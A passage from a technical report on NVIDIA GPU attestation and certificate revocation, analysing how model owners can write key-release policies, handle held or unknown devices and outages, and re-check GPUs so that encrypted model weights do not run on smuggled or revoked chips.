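NVIDIA's tools have handled certificate holds differently. The Python kit has a setting, `NV_ALLOW_HOLD_CERT`, off by default, that accepts held certificates in reference manifests. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to an earlier edition of its command-line tool described a broader flag, `--allow-cert-hold`, which let attestation continue when the OCSP status was a hold, with no mention of manifests. The later *Command Reference* doesn't list that flag. NVIDIA released four versions of the kit behind the tool between January and March 2026, so an auditor should check the installed version's options before relying on any published list.

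### Trust Outpost and sites without a network

Air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, are natural customers for encrypted models because they can't send their data to a cloud API. They are also the hardest places to check whether a chip has been revoked, because the record is on NVIDIA's server.

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* recommends both local verification and Trust Outpost for air-gapped networks. It credits local verification with "Zero network dependencies after setup", which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's description of a local verifier that contacts the company's cloud for manifests and certificate status. A verifier that can't reach the OCSP service and has no cached reply gets no certificate status for any GPU. It can still compare measurements with saved manifests, but a smuggled GPU with correct firmware would pass that check.

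Trust Outpost is meant to fill this gap. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises product for end-to-end GPU attestation that caches manifests and OCSP data. NVIDIA's licence terms define it more narrowly, as software for deploying "a caching solution" for that data. If the licence is more accurate, Trust Outpost supplies the data and separate on-premises software checks the evidence. Either way, the customer runs all of this software, so the model owner faces the same problem as with a local verifier on the customer's server.

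NVIDIA requires an agreement before a customer can obtain Trust Outpost. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, a customer with a subscription to NVIDIA Attestation can then get it as a container, a Kubernetes package or source code. Trust Outpost needs to contact NVIDIA's attestation services to fill its cache, so the customer has to configure it with a key that authenticates it to those services. The current edition of NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists Trust Outpost's network dependency as "Low", which is more accurate than the "None" in an earlier edition.

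Cached replies also expire. If NVIDIA's replies are typically valid for a day, as its sample reply was, a site that never connects would need someone to carry in a new set every day. Otherwise it would have to accept expired replies and might keep using a GPU long after NVIDIA revoked it. Caching also conflicts with the nonce, because a stored reply can't contain a new one. An operator who uses cached statuses has to turn the nonce off or accept a mismatch, which may be why NVIDIA made the nonce optional.

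A model owner who requires a matching nonce will therefore turn away customers that rely on a cache, whether or not their chips have been revoked. An owner who waives the requirement for air-gapped sites will accept replies until they expire, even if a chip has since been revoked. A rule that avoids both problems would be hard to design, because a site isolated from NVIDIA's server cannot get fresh status.

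NVIDIA's terms give some protection to people who depend on somebody else's cache, but less than they used to. The November 2025 terms required a company that cached attestation output for its customers to refresh it at least every 24 hours or tell them it was stale. The version last modified in September 2026 drops that limit. The company must now publish how often it caches the output and state that NVIDIA may update it more often. It must still tell its customers promptly if NVIDIA revokes any of the output. It also can't prevent them from using NVIDIA's services directly, so a model owner who doubts a cloud provider's cached status can look up the certificate with NVIDIA.

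### API keys and the difference between an account and a chip

NVIDIA's 2025 plan to require API keys would have given it another way to exclude users. NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation* describes a single service key for NRAS, the OCSP service and the RIM service. An organisation creates the key through an account on NVIDIA GPU Cloud, the company's online software catalogue. Anyone without a key would lose access to remote verification, certificate status and reference manifests.

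The plan was less strict than its headline. In the notice that set the 15 August 2025 deadline, NVIDIA also said that requests without valid keys would be rate-limited after that date, so they would be slowed but still answered.

Later documents suggest that NVIDIA still lets people use the services without keys. By March 2026, NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* described keys as "currently an optional step" that NVIDIA would later require for all production deployments. In June 2026, the NRAS key was still optional in Intel's interface, but Intel strongly recommended one for production and warned that users without one had no guarantee of availability and might be throttled. These documents don't show how NVIDIA's servers behave today, but a model owner can check by sending a request without a key.

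The rollout was a little untidy. When NVIDIA connected NRAS to its authorisation system in January 2025, the service processed requests even if they failed the authorisation check. According to the documentation for version 2.6.1 of the Python kit, administrators hadn't yet created any valid service keys, and using any key would make attestation fail. The way software presents a key then changed only ten days before the deadline.

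If NVIDIA enforced the requirement strictly, it could refuse an account to a company it suspected of holding smuggled GPUs. If the company ran its own verifier, it would then lose access for all its GPUs, including any bought lawfully. If the model owner's key-release service did the checking, the refusal would have no effect, because the service would use the model owner's key and the smuggled GPUs' certificates would still be valid. The company might also borrow a key from a partner.

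Every verifier that queries NVIDIA about a revoked GPU gets the same status, regardless of whose key it uses and even if the company sells the GPU. Refusing an account leaves no record about a particular GPU for a later buyer or another model owner to find.

If a GPU has been revoked, the key-release service can obtain a signed statement that NVIDIA has withdrawn its certificate. If an account is refused, the service gets no status, much as it would during a network fault. A lawful customer could cause the same failure by forgetting to renew a service key, which expires on a date the customer chose when creating it. A model owner can reasonably withhold the decryption key until the problem is fixed, but it has learned nothing about the chip.

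### NVIDIA as the only source of status

All four arrangements leave NVIDIA as the only source of revocation status. NRAS calls NVIDIA's OCSP service, and Intel gets its GPU statuses from NVIDIA with or without its local verifier. A local verifier can query another address, and Trust Outpost can supply a stored reply, but NVIDIA must have signed the reply either way. The OCSP standard allows another trusted signer, but the documented functions that create NVIDIA's OCSP client accept an address, connection options and cache limits, but not a different signer.

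A customer who disputes a revocation therefore can't get a different answer by changing verifiers, and neither can a model owner that distrusts NVIDIA's records. If NVIDIA hasn't revoked a smuggled GPU, because it doesn't know about the diversion or chooses not to act, the verifier will report the certificate as good under all four arrangements.

A model owner can add its own list of GPUs. Intel's sample token has a per-GPU identifier in the `ueid` claim, in the format that NRAS uses for version 3. A key-release service could compare this identifier with a list of chips that known customers have registered, and refuse any GPU that isn't on the list, even when NVIDIA reports its certificate as good.

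## Writing the release policy for revoked, held and unknown devices

Even if a verifier reports that NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate, the key-release service will release the key unless its release policy checks for revocation. A model owner is likely to start from a policy that came with its software, and several of those policies don't check the GPU's result.

### Trustee's ready-made policies

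Trustee, the key-release software of the open-source Confidential Containers project, decides in two stages whether to release a key. First, its attestation service has the CPU and GPU evidence verified, normally using NRAS for the GPU, and applies an *attestation policy* to the resulting claims. This produces a token that rates each component as affirming, warning, contraindicated or none, with the processor labeled `cpu0` and the first GPU `gpu0`. Trustee then applies a *resource policy* to the token and releases or withholds the key. The resource policy is the release policy, and it can use only the information in the token.

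According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the default resource policy allows every request unless the evidence comes from the "sample attester", a component that makes up evidence for testing. The requester must therefore use real protected hardware, but that hardware can be in any state. NVIDIA describes the same default as denying clients that have not presented valid evidence, and its test request, which uses made-up evidence, is refused. Someone who ran only that test could easily think the policy was stricter than it is.

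Confidential Containers recommends releasing secrets only when the token has an "affirming" rating, but its example policy checks only `cpu0`. Red Hat, which sells a supported build of Trustee, offers a Permissive profile for development, which allows all requests, and a Restricted profile for production (*Chapter 3. Configure*). The Restricted profile's default policy requires affirming results for both the CPU and the GPU (Red Hat, 2026).

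| Resource policy | Who gets a key | If the GPU's rating isn't affirming |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's Permissive profile | Any requester | Key released |
| Trustee's default | Any requester with evidence from real protected hardware | Key released |
| Confidential Containers' "affirming" example | Any machine with an affirming CPU result | Key released |
| Red Hat's Restricted profile | Any machine with affirming CPU and GPU results | Key withheld |

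The last column assumes that Trustee has issued a token, which may not happen when NRAS rejects a GPU. If NRAS returns error code 5002 and no usable claims for a revoked certificate, Trustee's verification may stop there, and the machine would get no key under any of the four policies. If NRAS instead returns claims that record the failure, Trustee could issue a token with a poor rating for `gpu0`, and only the Restricted profile would withhold the key. Confidential Containers doesn't document which of these happens. Until a model owner has tested this, it is safest to assume that the first three policies let a revoked GPU through.

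The Restricted profile also depends on the attestation policy giving a rejected GPU a poor rating. According to Red Hat, the default GPU attestation policy needs no reference values because NRAS does all the validation. The default should be enough if it reads NRAS's result correctly, which an owner can check in the generated file, `trustee-config-attestation-policy-gpu`. NVIDIA considers the default attestation policies appropriate in most cases.

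None of the published descriptions of these defaults mentions the GPU's certificate. Red Hat lists the main NRAS claims as verification status, firmware version, hardware model and confidential-computing capabilities. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes an affirming policy that covers the CPU and the "GPU RIM" (the reference manifest). A revoked GPU running an approved driver would match its manifest.

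Trustee's ratings also don't show whether the owner recognises a particular chip. Each component's rating summarises its scores for eight groups of properties, and scores from 2 to 31 count as affirming. In Red Hat's sample token, the GPU scores 2 for hardware and 3 for both configuration and executables. It scores 0 for the other five groups, including `instance-identity`, yet its overall rating is affirming.

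### Intel's default policies

Intel Trust Authority also lets customers write policies, and its default policies do even less. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) says that a default policy generally checks only that the evidence can be verified, and warns customers never to rely on it alone. Customers can't see or change the default policies.

By default, Intel issues a token even when a customer's policy isn't met, and lists the policy under `policy_ids_unmatched`. Intel refuses a token over an unmet policy only if the request sets `PolicyMustMatch` to true. Without that setting, a key-release service that checks only for a genuine Intel signature would accept a token even if all of the owner's policies had failed.

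The request also selects the policies, either through the API key or through policy identifiers. If the customer's machine obtains the token and passes it on, the machine's operator could leave out the strict policy. The key-release service should check that the owner's policy appears under `policy_ids_matched` and compare its hash, which Intel includes so that the relying party can detect later changes to the policy.

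Intel doesn't offer the service to customers residing in the People's Republic of China. This would stop a smuggler's customer there from opening an account, but a model owner elsewhere could still submit the same GPU's evidence.

### A policy that tests every GPU's certificate

Trustee, Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA's attestation software all accept policies in Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent. A Rego rule holds only if all its conditions are true. If a condition refers to a missing field, the condition is undefined and the rule doesn't hold.

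The policy below is for NVIDIA's software, which a model owner could run on its own key-release server. The software verifies the evidence and gives the policy a list with one set of claims per device. The policy requires eight GPUs, each with a valid certificate, an OCSP status of "good" and no hold warning.

```rego
package policy
import future.keywords.every

default nv_match := false

nv_match {
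  count(input) == 8
  every gpu in input {
    gpu["x-nvidia-device-type"] == "gpu"
    chain := gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain"]
    chain["x-nvidia-cert-status"] == "valid"
    chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
    gpu["x-nvidia-attestation-warning"] == null
  }
}
```

`package policy` gives the policy the name that NVIDIA's software requires, and the `import` line makes the keyword `every` available. The `default` line makes the answer false unless the rule below it holds, so a missing claim leads to a refusal.

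NVIDIA's software reads the value of one rule, `nv_match`. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* specifies that if this rule isn't true, attestation fails with the error `NVAT_RC_RP_POLICY_MISMATCH`.

`count(input) == 8` requires claims for exactly eight devices. In Rego, an `every` statement about an empty list is true, so without the count, a request with no GPUs could satisfy the policy.

`every gpu in input` applies the remaining conditions to each device, so a single revoked GPU makes the rule fail. The next line requires each device to be a GPU, so if a server's NVSwitch chips also appear in the list, they would need separate conditions.

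`chain := ...` gives a short name to the group of fields for the GPU's own certificate chain, not the fields with the same names for the driver or firmware manifest.

The next two lines require that the verifier found the chain valid and that the OCSP server returned "good". The OCSP test is written as `== "good"` because `!= "revoked"` would also accept "unknown".

The last condition requires the hold warning to be empty, because the sample tokens from NVIDIA and Intel both show `null` for a healthy GPU. If a live token shows "false" instead, the owner should change this line, which would otherwise refuse every GPU.

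NVIDIA's software already tests part of this. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* describes the settings that control how the software produces the claims. By default, they require an OCSP status of "good" and a matching nonce, but whoever runs the verifier can relax them. The Rego policy acts as a second test, so a changed setting doesn't silently change who gets a key.

Besides testing certificates, a production policy should at least require successful measurement checks, secure boot and disabled debugging. The owner might also require a matching OCSP nonce through `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches`, but should first confirm that its software produces that field. Intel's sample token includes it, but NVIDIA's sample claims do not.

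### Mistakes in published examples

Some vendors' examples, though a natural starting point, don't do what they appear to. The sample in NVIDIA's guide is meant to check that every GPU's measurements match, but it uses the bare condition `result.measres`, whose value is the text "success" or "fail". Rego treats any defined value other than false as true, so "fail" satisfies the condition. The condition has to be `result.measres == "success"`.

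Intel's sample for a single GPU has the opposite problem and would reject a healthy GPU. Its `matched_measurements` rule requires the list of mismatches to be empty, but also requires the claim that measurements match to be false, and that claim is true for a healthy GPU. Intel's later example for several GPUs is better because it requires a successful overall result, but it doesn't check the certificate fields, so it would reject a revoked GPU only if revocation makes the overall result false.

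Confidential Containers' examples use both `allow` and `allowed` as the name of the deciding rule. If an owner used the wrong one, probably nobody would get a key, which would be easy to notice.

Moving the certificate policy to Intel's service requires a few changes. The deciding rule must be named `match`, and the policy must use `object.keys` to list the claims for several GPUs, which are under `input.nvgpu.claim_details`. Intel supports only some of Rego's functions and rejects comments.

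In Trustee, NRAS's claims appear in the evidence section of `gpu0`. The certificate tests fit best in the GPU attestation policy, where a failure can lower the rating that the resource policy reads. Red Hat currently allows only one confidential GPU per container, so its customers can test `gpu0` without a loop. They should still require `gpu0` to be present, because otherwise an operator might send evidence only for the CPU.

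### Certificates on hold

NVIDIA uses certificate holds, which are revocations it can lift, to mark early-access drivers and firmware. In December 2024 it made NRAS refuse such software by default, and in the same week it added a matching setting, `allow_hold_cert`, to its attestation kit. Version 2.1.3 of the kit, released on 9 December, included fixes for setting `allow_hold_cert` correctly, so an auditor who finds an earlier version shouldn't assume the setting works.

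The setting is off by default, but whoever runs the kit can turn it on. NVIDIA's C++ kit has a function that allows "certificate hold revocations" in general, though NVIDIA describes it only for manifests. As with the NRAS request header, the wording doesn't make clear whether a GPU whose own certificate is on hold would also pass.

The policy above does not depend on the answer. OCSP reports a held certificate as revoked, so a held GPU fails the test for "good". The warning condition is therefore mainly useful for held drivers, assuming the warning also covers manifests. An owner who wants a partner to test an early-access driver can remove that condition and turn on the setting for that partner. The two conditions on the GPU's own chain still apply.

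NVIDIA could also place a hold on a GPU's certificate while it investigates a suspected diversion. The model owner then has to decide whether to release the key before the facts are known. Refusing seems the better rule, because the owner can still release the key once NVIDIA lifts the hold but can't take it back after the machine has it. Refusing also protects against a forged certificate that NVIDIA's server reports as on hold.

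Refusing keys to held GPUs would lock out customers whose chips NVIDIA suspended by mistake. An owner could allow a known customer's held GPUs for, say, seven days. The attestation claims don't include the revocation date, so the key-release service would have to record when it first detected the hold.

### Five kinds of unknown device

A GPU may be "unknown" for quite different reasons, and a policy that treats all unknown GPUs the same will be too lenient or turn away good customers.

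| Case | Documented default | Strict choice | Cost of the strict choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSP answers "unknown" | NVIDIA's software fails the GPU, because it requires "good" | Refuse, and check that the query went to the right server | Delays for new products that NVIDIA hasn't yet added to the service |
| The chain doesn't lead to NVIDIA | NRAS returns an error | Refuse | Very low, apart from driver faults that garble the chain |
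| Unsupported architecture | The architecture claim should be false, and Intel's C client returns an error | Refuse | Customers with older or very new GPUs can't run the model |
| The status service can't be reached | NVIDIA's software and NRAS return an error | Refuse and retry | No new keys during an outage |
| Genuine and unrevoked, but not on the owner's list | The GPU passes | Refuse until the customer registers it | Work for both sides whenever a customer adds or replaces a GPU |

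A chain that doesn't lead to NVIDIA's root is the easiest case to refuse, because the owner has no evidence that the chip is an NVIDIA GPU and a waiver would give the weights to an unidentified device. An "unknown" from OCSP is weaker evidence of trouble, since a genuine chip can produce it. But the owner still can't tell whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate, so it makes sense to withhold the key and ask NVIDIA whether its OCSP service covers that product.

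NVIDIA defines the claim `x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check` as true when the GPU is from the Ampere or Hopper generation. That definition is probably out of date, because the claim is also true in Intel's sample token for a `GB100`, which is a Blackwell chip. An owner who wants to restrict an AI model to particular chips can instead test the `hwmodel` claim, which gives the GPU's hardware model.

GPU support also varies between tools. Intel has validated the H100 and B200, and its Go and C clients also list the H200 and B100. With the C client, one unsupported GPU makes evidence collection fail for the whole server, so a customer could lose access to a model that the server's other GPUs are allowed to run.

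The customer may not be able to tell these cases apart. Trustee's refusal in NVIDIA's test reads only "Access denied by policy". The key-release service should record the claims or error code behind each refusal, so that the owner's support staff can tell a customer whether to update a driver, wait for a service to recover or contact NVIDIA about the chip.

A diverted chip that NVIDIA hasn't revoked belongs in the last row of the table, and only a list of known GPUs would exclude it.

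### Lists that the model owner keeps

A model owner can use the `ueid` identifier in each GPU's claims to keep its own lists, without asking NVIDIA or a government to revoke anything. For an allowlist, the owner adds a set named `registered` to the policy and puts one more condition inside the `every` block:

```rego
registered[gpu.ueid]
```

The condition is true only if the identifier is in the set, so an unregistered GPU fails.

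The owner could fill the list by attesting each customer's machines once at installation and recording the identifiers. That first attestation has to happen under conditions the owner trusts, for example on the day a known supplier delivers the server. If customers could submit any identifiers they liked, a customer with smuggled GPUs could register those too.

A blocklist is easier to maintain because the owner lists only the chips it wants to exclude, such as GPUs that a customer has reported stolen. The condition would be `not blocked[gpu.ueid]`. If a token has no `ueid`, the lookup is undefined in Rego and `not` turns that into true, so the GPU passes. This could happen in practice, because NVIDIA's sample GPU claims have no `ueid` field, although its reference lists one. The policy should therefore first require the identifier to be present.

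A blocklist also can't catch a chip that nobody has reported. An allowlist doesn't depend on reports, but it works only if it is specific enough. If one customer resells a registered GPU to another, who takes it abroad, a single allowlist for all customers would still approve the chip. With a separate list for each customer, the chip would be rejected when it appeared under the second customer's account.

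Trustee makes separate lists fairly easy, because a resource policy can read the path of the requested key. Confidential Containers gives an example policy that sets different conditions for keys stored under "red" and "blue". An owner could store a copy of the decryption key under each customer's name and link it to a list of that customer's GPUs.

Lists of this kind are better kept in the owner's key-release service, which already receives the identifiers in Intel's token. Intel's service allows only ten policies per subscription, and any administrator of the account can read their text.

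The two kinds of list also differ in how many model owners an error affects and who can correct it. A GPU that NVIDIA has revoked fails the check for every model owner who runs it, and only NVIDIA can restore the GPU. A GPU on one owner's blocklist can still run everyone else's models, and its operator can take the dispute to that owner. But an owner that keeps its own blocklist has to find the facts itself and justify each decision to the customer.

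### When the status service is down

A release policy must specify what happens when the verifier can't get a certificate's status. A system that fails closed withholds the key, and one that fails open releases it.

A status service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the key-release service fails closed, no machine can get a new key during those hours. Machines that already have a key keep working unless something forces them to request a new one. A customer who starts 20 jobs a day, or 7,300 a year, would have about seven of them run into an outage.

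The expected time without new keys grows when a release depends on several services. With Intel's composite attestation, a key may need Intel's service, NRAS, the OCSP service and the RIM service. If each were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, all four would be working 99.6% of the time, leaving about 35 hours a year without new keys. Three of the four are NVIDIA's and may well fail together, which would lower the total.

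The effect also depends on how the lost hours are spread. Retries would hide most outages of a minute or two. One outage of nearly nine hours on a working day could stop a hospital from restarting a system it relies on, and the customer would blame the model owner.

Failing open avoids this, but it stops only operators who aren't trying to get around it. Even if outages are so rare that a revoked GPU is refused 99.9% of the time, a script that requests the key every ten minutes will sooner or later run during an outage, and one release is enough to start the model. If the verifier is on the operator's own premises, he can cause the failure himself by blocking the connection to NVIDIA.

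Web browsers faced the same problem when they used OCSP to check website certificates. Most accepted a certificate if the server didn't answer, because otherwise a fault at one issuer would have made many websites unreachable. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, announced that Chrome would stop making these online checks by default. He compared a check that fails open to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, since an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually also block the status query. The queries also slowed browsing and showed certificate issuers which sites people visited.

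Chrome switched to a list of important revocations that Google sends to the browser in advance. Certificate issuers have since moved to lists too. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to a large share of websites, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists.

Operators under this pressure first accepted missing answers to revocation checks and then largely stopped checking. A model owner is under less pressure. A browser may check dozens of sites in an hour for someone who won't wait, whereas a key-release service makes only a few checks when a job starts. Loading a large model also takes far longer than an OCSP query, and the owner can agree in the customer's contract what happens in an outage. Still, refusing a key stops a paying customer's work, while wrongly releasing one may go unnoticed, so the owner has a commercial incentive to be lenient.

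NVIDIA already loosened one check for operators' convenience in February 2025, when it added a command-line option to turn off the OCSP nonce. NVIDIA says the option is for high-performance uses that rely on cached replies. When the nonce is off, it highly recommends encrypted connections to the OCSP service to reduce the risk that someone replays an old reply.

The browsers' solution isn't available for GPUs yet. It would need NVIDIA to publish a signed list of revoked device certificates that verifiers could download once a day. NVIDIA's documented tools have settings for the addresses of the OCSP, RIM and attestation services, but no setting for the address of such a list.

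A model owner can get part of the benefit from cached replies. The key-release service would first try a live query with a nonce and, if that failed, accept an unexpired "good" reply stored for the same GPU. If replies lasted a day and the service renewed them every 12 hours, each would have at least 12 hours left when an outage began, enough to cover the whole 8.8 hours in the example.

Under this rule, an operator who blocks the live query can keep getting keys for at most a day after NVIDIA revokes his GPU, because there will be no "good" reply newer than the revocation. A GPU with no stored reply gets no key until the status service recovers. Stored replies can't pass a nonce check, so the key-release service should keep them on the model owner's server, where the customer can't swap in older ones.

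For valuable weights, this arrangement seems better than failing open or refusing at the first error.

### What cloud key services can test

Many companies keep their keys in a cloud provider's key management service, which can make release conditional on attestation. The available conditions mostly concern the virtual machine and its software.

Google's Confidential Space runs containers in confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the facts a policy can test, which come from the Confidential Space image, the workload container and the virtual machine. For instance, `assertion.dbgstat` distinguishes the debug image from the production one. These tests can keep a key from the wrong software, but the correct software can run on a machine with a revoked GPU. Testing that the GPU was in confidential mode wouldn't exclude revoked GPUs either, because they can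 still enter that mode.

Amazon's Key Management Service can check measurements of a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment inside a virtual machine, or of the image that an attested virtual machine booted from. These measurements identify software, as Google's container tests do, but they don't include NVIDIA's finding on a GPU's certificate.

Microsoft's Azure Key Vault can release a key when a token from an attestation service contains the claims named in the key's policy, so the decision depends on which GPU claims the service puts in the token. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026) proposes a standard set of claims for Azure virtual machines with confidential NVIDIA GPUs. Its authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, which suggests that the companies intend to use it. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document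 that expires in November 2026, and it doesn't describe what Key Vault accepts today. An owner who plans to rely on Azure should check a live token for the certificate fields.

In all three clouds, a model owner can get around these limits by running a small key-release service of its own. The service checks the token from NRAS or Intel, applies the certificate policy and the owner's list, and only then asks the cloud for the key. The cloud releases the key only if the request comes from that service.

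The cloud's identity system could accept NRAS tokens directly, without the extra service, only if NRAS published its signing keys in the form that system expects. Even then, the system would probably read only the overall token, and a condition on that token couldn't distinguish a revoked chip from an outdated driver or compare a `ueid` with the owner's list.

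## Re-checking after the key has been released

Once a machine has received the decryption key and loaded the model, it doesn't need the key-release service again. If NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate an hour later, the service can refuse to release the key again, but the weights are already in the GPU's memory. The model keeps answering requests until the machine restarts, its session ends or the model owner's software forces another check.

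NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event" and presents this as an advantage because the check adds no latency to individual requests. But NVIDIA (2024) recommended "performing regular attestation" in its release notes for the H100's confidential mode, as good practice before deploying workloads. It didn't specify an interval or what should happen to a running GPU that fails.

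### How long a revoked GPU can keep working

Suppose someone reports that a running GPU is a smuggled one. Five delays separate the report from the moment the GPU loses the model.

| Symbol | Delay | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| D | From the report to the decision to revoke | NVIDIA |
| P | From the decision until the OCSP server stops returning "good" | NVIDIA |
| C | How long a verifier may keep using an earlier "good" reply | Whoever runs the verifier, up to the expiry time NVIDIA signed |
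| K | How long an attestation token based on that reply stays valid | Whoever runs the verifier |
| R | From the key's release to the next check that can stop the model | The model owner, if its software forces a check; otherwise the machine's operator |

In the worst case each delay begins when the previous one ends, so the longest possible time T is their sum:

T = D + P + C + K + R

The last three can be worked out for a particular deployment, such as one with a one-hour status cache, a five-minute token and a daily re-check. The five minutes come from Intel's sample token, which expires 300 seconds after it is issued. The hour is an assumption, because NVIDIA documents a setting for how long its client stores OCSP replies but gives no default. The daily re-check is also an assumption, as is the model stopping as soon as it fails one.

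A verifier stores a "good" reply just before noon on Monday, and at noon NVIDIA's server starts to return "revoked". The verifier can use the stored reply until 1 p.m. A machine that attests just before then gets a token that lasts until 1:05 p.m. If the machine presents the token at the last moment, it receives the key and runs until its next check, at 1:05 p.m. on Tuesday. That check finds the revocation:

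C + K + R = 1 hour + 5 minutes + 24 hours = 25 hours 5 minutes after publication

Most machines would lose access sooner. If a machine was already running at noon and its daily check falls at a random time, its next check would come about 12 hours later on average.

Without re-checks, R is however long the machine runs before it next needs the key. If the same server runs for 30 days, the GPU can keep the model for 30 days, 1 hour and 5 minutes after publication, nearly 29 times as long. The run could last even longer, because an operator who learns that NVIDIA has revoked the GPU has good reason never to restart the server. Only a crash, a power cut or a hardware fault would then end the run.

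Assuming a one-hour cache is also optimistic. In NVIDIA's sample, a "good" reply took a day to expire. If the operator can replay an old reply until it expires, the total with a daily re-check would be 48 hours and 5 minutes.

NVIDIA's attestation documentation gives no figures for D and P, which could be much longer than the other delays. If NVIDIA took 60 days to investigate a report and publish the revocation, a daily re-check would bring the total to about 61 days. Re-checking hourly would shorten that by 23 hours, or less than 2%. Frequent re-checks therefore help most once NVIDIA can revoke quickly.

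### What NVIDIA's reference architecture provides

NVIDIA doesn't set a limit on R. Its *Required Capabilities* chapter requires fresh evidence and a fresh nonce before the key is released, but no check afterwards. The chapter of the same name in the edition for plain virtual machines also requires no check after release. NVIDIA's release sequence ends once the model starts accepting traffic.

When a model owner disables a key, decryption should fail "during boot or startup" and the service should not "run with stale access", according to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. That covers a machine that is starting up, but NVIDIA lists no separate result for one that has already decrypted the weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* also provides for emergency disablement, which "stops key release for approved or suspect workloads". It requires a record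 of who ordered the disablement, why, what it affected and how to approve recovery, but includes no instruction to stop models that already have their keys.

NVIDIA expects the workload to fail closed "with an actionable error" if the key-release service goes down. This probably means only that a machine requesting a key won't get one, since a running model has no reason to contact the service. Read strictly, though, it could mean that running models stop too. Customers who need to know which will happen should ask for the answer in writing.

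When a model owner changes the model or its key, NVIDIA wants the owner to register the new version, update the release policy and retire the old key, which should then be unavailable. This too affects only machines that request a key.

One hint of repeated checks comes from NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which describes a system for virtual machines that uses attestation and key-management products from Fortanix, a security company. The system's operators monitor several signals, including "attestation heartbeats", which suggests that the machine reports its state at intervals. NVIDIA doesn't specify the interval or what happens to a running model if a heartbeat is missed.

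### Ways to shorten the gap

The model owner can remove most of the delay from caches and tokens. A live OCSP query with a nonce reduces C to roughly zero. K also falls to roughly zero if the key-release service sends the evidence to the verifier itself instead of accepting a token from the machine. In the example, these changes save an hour and five minutes out of about 25 hours. The remaining 24 hours are R, and reducing R requires acting on a machine that already has the key.

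| Measure | Cost in latency | Cost in availability | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-attestation before each session | One attestation before the user's first answer | No new sessions while the verifier is down | The model owner's software in the virtual machine, and the verifier |
| A lease on the key | None for users if renewed in the background | A running model stops if an outage outlasts the lease | The model owner's software and the key-release service |
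| Short-lived keys | Decrypting and loading the weights again each time | No reload during an outage | The model owner, the key-release service and a customer who accepts the pauses |
| A new key for each model version | One reload per version | Customers with the old version can't restart it once the owner retires its key | The model owner, and a customer who wants the new version |
| Shutting down the virtual machine | A full restart | The model is offline until the machine passes again | The machine's operator, or the model owner's software inside it |

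Few measurements have been published for the second column. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* tells operators to measure attestation latency, key-release latency, the time to decrypt and load a model, and restart time, but gives no figures. In NVIDIA's benchmarks of the steady overhead of confidential computing, throughput per GPU fell by 1.0% to 7.5% with the Qwen 3.5 model on a Blackwell Ultra server, depending on load and input length. The model was already running in those tests, so they don't show how much overhead a re-check would add.

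All five measures assume that the GPU is real and runs approved firmware, which may well be true of a smuggled GPU. They come too late against a fake GPU with a stolen signing key, because whoever runs it can copy the weights on the first day.

### Re-attestation before each session

A session might be one user's conversation or one batch job. Before each session starts, a program in the virtual machine requests a new nonce, collects new evidence from the CPU and GPUs, and sends it for checking. If a GPU fails the check, the program refuses the session. R becomes the length of the longest session, so the owner also has to cap session length. Otherwise, an operator could keep one session open for a month.

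If an attestation took two seconds (an assumption, as I found no published figure), the user would wait that much longer for the first answer. The delay would hardly matter for an overnight job, but it would annoy someone using a voice assistant. An hourly background check avoids the wait and still keeps R to an hour.

Re-checking also increases the load on the verifier. An eight-GPU server needs only one request to Intel per check, but a customer checking 1,000 such servers hourly would send 24,000 requests a day, enough to make throttling a concern for anyone without an NRAS key.

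### Leases and short-lived keys

A lease lets a machine use the key for a fixed time, after which the machine must pass attestation again. The key and the decrypted weights remain on the machine when the lease runs out. A program in the virtual machine has to erase them or shut the machine down, so the lease is effective only if that program works.

The model owner can have some confidence in the lease program if the owner wrote it. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, from the edition for plain virtual machines, describes a setup in which the model owner builds the whole guest image, including the attestation client and start-up logic, with remote login disabled. An operator who removed the lease program would change the image's measurements and so get no key at the next start.

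The model owner controls less on Kubernetes. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the owner builds the workload image, while the software supplier and the platform operator control the confidential guest, the runtime policy and the configuration of the key-release service. The owner should therefore put the lease program in its own workload image. It should also settle who can edit the key-release settings, because the platform operator may be the one holding the smuggled GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the key-release service and its cache to the software supplier and the key-release authority, which is safer.

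The lease program has to treat a missing reply as a failed renewal, or an operator could keep a revoked GPU running by blocking its connection. Because the operator can block renewals, R equals the full length of the lease, however often the program tries to renew it. With a 24-hour lease renewed every hour, a revoked GPU would stop within about an hour of the verifier learning of the revocation if the connection stays open, but could run for up to 24 hours if the operator blocks it. The program should also time the lease with a clock that the operator can't set back.

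Leases make running models vulnerable to outages that would otherwise only prevent new models from starting. If a program renews a one-hour lease every 30 minutes, the model can always survive an outage of up to 30 minutes. A longer outage could stop any leased model, including those on lawfully bought GPUs. A 24-hour lease renewed hourly would survive an outage of almost 23 hours, but it would also let a hostile operator keep running a model for up to a day after its chips were revoked. The longer lease seems better for most customers, since NVIDIA probably takes much more than a day to decide on a revocation.

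Short-lived keys do little on their own. A machine needs the key only to decrypt the weights. Once it has done so, the key's expiry matters only if the machine has to decrypt them again, for example because the owner's software discards the decrypted copy every night.

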